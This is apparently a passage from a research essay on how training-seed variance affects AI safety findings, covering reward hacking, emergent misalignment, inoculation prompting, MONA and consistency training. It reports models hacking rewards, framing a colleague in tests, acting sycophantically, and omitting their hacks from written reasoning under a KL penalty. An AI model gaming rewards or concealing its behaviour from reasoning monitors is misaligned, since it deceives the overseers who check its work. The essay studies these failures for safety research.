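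Prompts clearly influence whether models hack. Neither GPT-OSS model hacked after reading documents alone, but both learned to when the prompt also described the hacks. It is less clear whether these hints change misalignment among models that already hack. Olmo 7B averaged 52% on Frame Colleague with documents and 57.5% with documents and hints, a difference far smaller than the gap between two seeds of the same version.

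UK AISI investigated the KL penalty better than any other factor. Golechha and colleagues first noticed its effect by comparing two runs. The model trained with the penalty did not mention its hack in its written reasoning, while the model trained without it discussed the hack openly. This difference could easily have come from the seeds. In June 2026, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B, and the penalty again made the reasoning less faithful. One pair of runs with a Qwen model was consistent with this. About 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly 100% was with it.

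With three runs in each group, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if the groups separate perfectly. A one-sided test gives 0.05, which is fair here if all three seeds were new, because the first pair had already suggested the direction. The effect looks real, and it matters for the other comparisons. Models that reasoned openly about their hacks were about three times as likely to behave badly on the misalignment tests, so two labs could disagree about emergent misalignment just because they used different penalties.

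Nobody can yet isolate the effect of the environment. The Kimi experiment had more varied hacks than AISI's, but it also had no documents, no hints and a different mix of models. The scoring also differed, because Golechha and colleagues found that the original grader sometimes marked gibberish or confusion from small models as misaligned, and they replaced it with a stricter one. Measuring the effect of the environment would require training one model in both sets of environments, with the same grader and several seeds in each.

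### Possible, common or preventable

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating different claims as one. "Reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment", "reward hacking usually leads to emergent misalignment" and "inoculation prompting prevents emergent misalignment" need different evidence, so a replication can support one without settling the others.

One run is enough to show that a behavior can occur. For example, the Olmo 7B model framed its colleague in 65% of trials, and the Kimi result can't refute that. Researchers can also choose the most extreme run or checkpoint for this purpose, provided that they say so and confirm the behavior with fresh trials. They still have to rule out a faulty grader. To attribute the behavior to hacking, they also need a control trained in the same way with the loopholes closed. For example, AISI's control for Olmo 7B also drifted toward misalignment,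 which made the increase in the most misaligned run less certain.

A claim about frequency needs a set of runs that nobody selected by outcome, a rule for counting a run as misaligned, and the runs that never hacked. The overall rate is a product:

P(misaligned after hacking) = P(learns to hack) × P(misaligned, given that it hacks)

Suppose that half of all runs learn to hack and 60% of those become misaligned. The overall rate is then 30%. A paper that drops the runs without hacking will report 60%, and one that keeps them will report 30%, although both are describing the same data. Each figure is useful for something. A developer who wants to know the risk of a training procedure needs the 30%, while a researcher who studies how hacking spreads needs the 60%. (The formula leaves out models that become misaligned without hacking, which would need a separate count.)

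None of the studies comes close to measuring these probabilities well. AISI's four document-trained Olmo runs all hacked, but they came from two models, and their Frame Colleague rates ranged from 15% to 65%. Either two or four of the runs count as misaligned, depending on the cutoff.

To show that an intervention works, researchers need several runs with it and several without it, and the comparison has to account for variation between runs. AISI tested inoculation prompting with six runs of Olmo 7B, each using a different version of the prompt. Inoculated models had the highest misalignment on two of the evaluations, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But with one run per prompt, researchers can't tell whether the prompt or the seed caused this. Those runs also used a KL penalty, which seems to reduce misalignment in this setup, so inoculation may have had little left to prevent.

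Because Jose and Stastny repeated each condition, their result is stronger evidence that inoculation can work, though it applies only to Llama-3.3-70B in one environment. AISI's result is too weak to contradict theirs or to count as a failed replication. However, AISI's result and the variation between inoculated runs in Wong and colleagues' benchmark are both reasons not to assume that inoculation works everywhere.

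### When a failed run looks safe

A model that has learned nothing will not exploit a loophole, and this can distort a safety result, as in Heath's reproduction of MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). MONA trains an agent to plan only a short way ahead, while an overseer with more foresight scores its actions. The agent should then have no reason to begin a long scheme that is rewarded only later.

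*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid game in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the data released with the original work, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% hacking, while MONA with a perfect overseer ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behavior. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data but did not rerun the training, so this check gives no evidence about new seeds. The original experiments averaged ten trials, so the 91.5% could mean that all ten agents hacked most of the time, or that nine always hacked and one rarely did.

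Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what it was supposed to in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes if each ran to the 50-step limit, compared with about a million steps in the original. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than scoring once, so an agent this weak may never have been able to hack. Heath acknowledges this and says the main problem was too little training.

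Training an agent with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps would settle whether the learned overseer prevented hacking, and it would take little compute. If this agent doesn't hack either, the absence of hacking can't be credited to the overseer. If it does hack, the overseer probably prevented hacking, although it may have done so by giving a signal too poor to learn anything from. Heath's runs mostly used single seeds, so the comparison would need to be repeated across seeds whatever the first result.

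The same confusion can arise with capable language models. AISI's document-trained GPT-OSS runs never hacked, so they can't show whether hacking makes those models misaligned. In one of the original misalignment tests, a model had to decode a simple cipher before it could misbehave. Most of the open models couldn't decode it and scored zero, so Golechha and colleagues dropped the test. A run tested during one of the temporary collapses in reward would also look safe, but it might be hacking again a few hundred steps later.

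Researchers need to report safety and competence together for each run. If half the runs solve the task and hack while the other half do neither, the averages show moderate skill and moderate hacking, and hide that every competent run hacked. A study of interventions can set a minimum skill level in advance and count runs below it as training failures, separate from safe and unsafe runs. Deleting the failed runs would hide cases where an intervention appears to work only because it makes the model incompetent.

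### One run, one observation

The error bars in safety papers often reflect only evaluation noise, not differences between training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of emergent misalignment, uses one seed for each of 104 combinations of model and training data. It states that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between training runs.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, and tested whether its written reasoning influenced the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, while replacing it with meaningless filler changed 40.3%. The gap of 0.126 suggests the first half of the reasoning carried some information that mattered to the decision. A negative gap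 would mean the half-finished reasoning changed the model's decisions more often than filler did.

They then trained three runs with a reward for correct decisions and three with an added bonus for depending on the reasoning.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

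With the plain reward, the measured effect changed sign between seeds. Each of the six results was statistically significant when Mendi and Bent tested it across evaluation examples. A researcher who ran only the second seed could have reported (p = 0.0015) that training for accuracy makes the reasoning worse than filler. The third seed alone would have supported the opposite conclusion even more strongly. Each conclusion would have held for the model tested, but not for the reward in general.

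Runs with the bonus did better on average, but a permutation test on the six runs gives p = 0.5. Of the nine possible pairings of a run with the bonus and a run without it, the bonus run does better in six, does worse in two and ties in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers should compare rewards across independent training runs, which is clearly right. In Jose and Stastny's document experiment, by contrast, every run with documents scored above every run without them, so comparing just one run of each would have given the same result.

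Another approach is to count how often an effect goes in a given direction. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied methods that fine-tune a model to agree with itself, for example across differently worded prompts. The same seed problem arises here, although this is not reinforcement learning. They gave models a specific fault, then applied seven such methods. Most runs used five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five seeds each.

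The size of the effect varied so much that the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so runs were counted by whether the behavior increased or decreased. Emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of 160 runs and reward hacking in 63% of 175. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs and usually got worse. For models that relied on misleading cues in the data, increases and decreases were evenly split.

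Counting only the sign of each run's change prevents a few extreme runs from deciding the result, but those runs may matter most. A method that lowers misalignment by one point in nine runs and raises it by 60 in the tenth gets a 90% success rate. The significance tests also treated all the runs as independent. If the different methods started from the same faulty copies of each model, as the design suggests, the 174 sycophancy runs came from only about 27 copies. The sycophancy pattern is probably strong enough to survive a stricter test, but the published p-value of less than one in ten billion is far too small.

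Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the first stage had failed to create the fault. This was reasonable, because a model can't lose a fault it never had. These runs pose the same problem as the agents that never learned to hack, but excluding them kept it from affecting the result.

### From many small runs to one large one

A developer who can afford only one large run can still train many small models with the same method and hope that their failure rate carries over to the large one. Whether that is reasonable depends on what exactly the developer expects to carry over.

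Small runs are most useful for predicting large ones when they reveal what drives the outcome. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' count of winning groups worked across model sizes, and Deng and colleagues' simulator carried over from a small model to a larger one. In both cases, the researchers applied the same rule to measurements of each model. A developer could likewise measure how often a large model produces a hack by chance before training begins, which is much safer than assuming that it will fail as often as a small one.

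A failure rate alone is less likely to transfer to other models. When Africa and Mani ran their experiment on two 70-billion-parameter models, some effects reversed, and reward hacking got worse instead of better. They call this finding exploratory because they ran only one seed per combination on those models. Across the eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, susceptibility to emergent misalignment had no clear relationship with size. More seeds might reveal a trend, but until one is found, developers can't use it to extrapolate failure rates from one model size to another.

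Adding one run at each of several network sizes doesn't solve this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), part of the same work as Zhao and colleagues' study, shows that following one seed from small networks to large ones could give either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on when that seed switched between the failed and successful groups. A developer who saw the smooth curve might be too confident about the next size up.

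Small runs without hacking are also weaker evidence than those with it. If three of ten small models learn to hack, the developer knows the method allows it. If none do, the models may have been too weak to find the loophole, like Heath's agents. Greater ability can also reduce hacking, as it seemed to when Wong and colleagues made the problems easier, so small runs can overestimate hacking in larger models as well as underestimate it.

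Even if a developer knew the failure rate exactly, they would still have to test the finished large model to judge which group it belongs to. The small-run rate only sets the starting estimate. Suppose that 30% of runs go wrong, and that a safety test catches 80% of bad models and passes 90% of good ones. A model that passes then has a 9% chance of being bad (0.06 out of 0.69). If the true failure rate at the larger size is 60%, that chance is 25%, so an error in the rate transferred from small runs matters a great deal even after a fairly good test.

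The small runs may be most useful for checking the test. When a configuration produces good models on some seeds and bad ones on others, the developer has models that differ only in seed and already knows which are which. If the test can't tell them apart, a pass by the large model gives little reason for confidence. Even a test that can tell them apart may fail on a larger model that hides its behavior better, so the 80% figure may not transfer.
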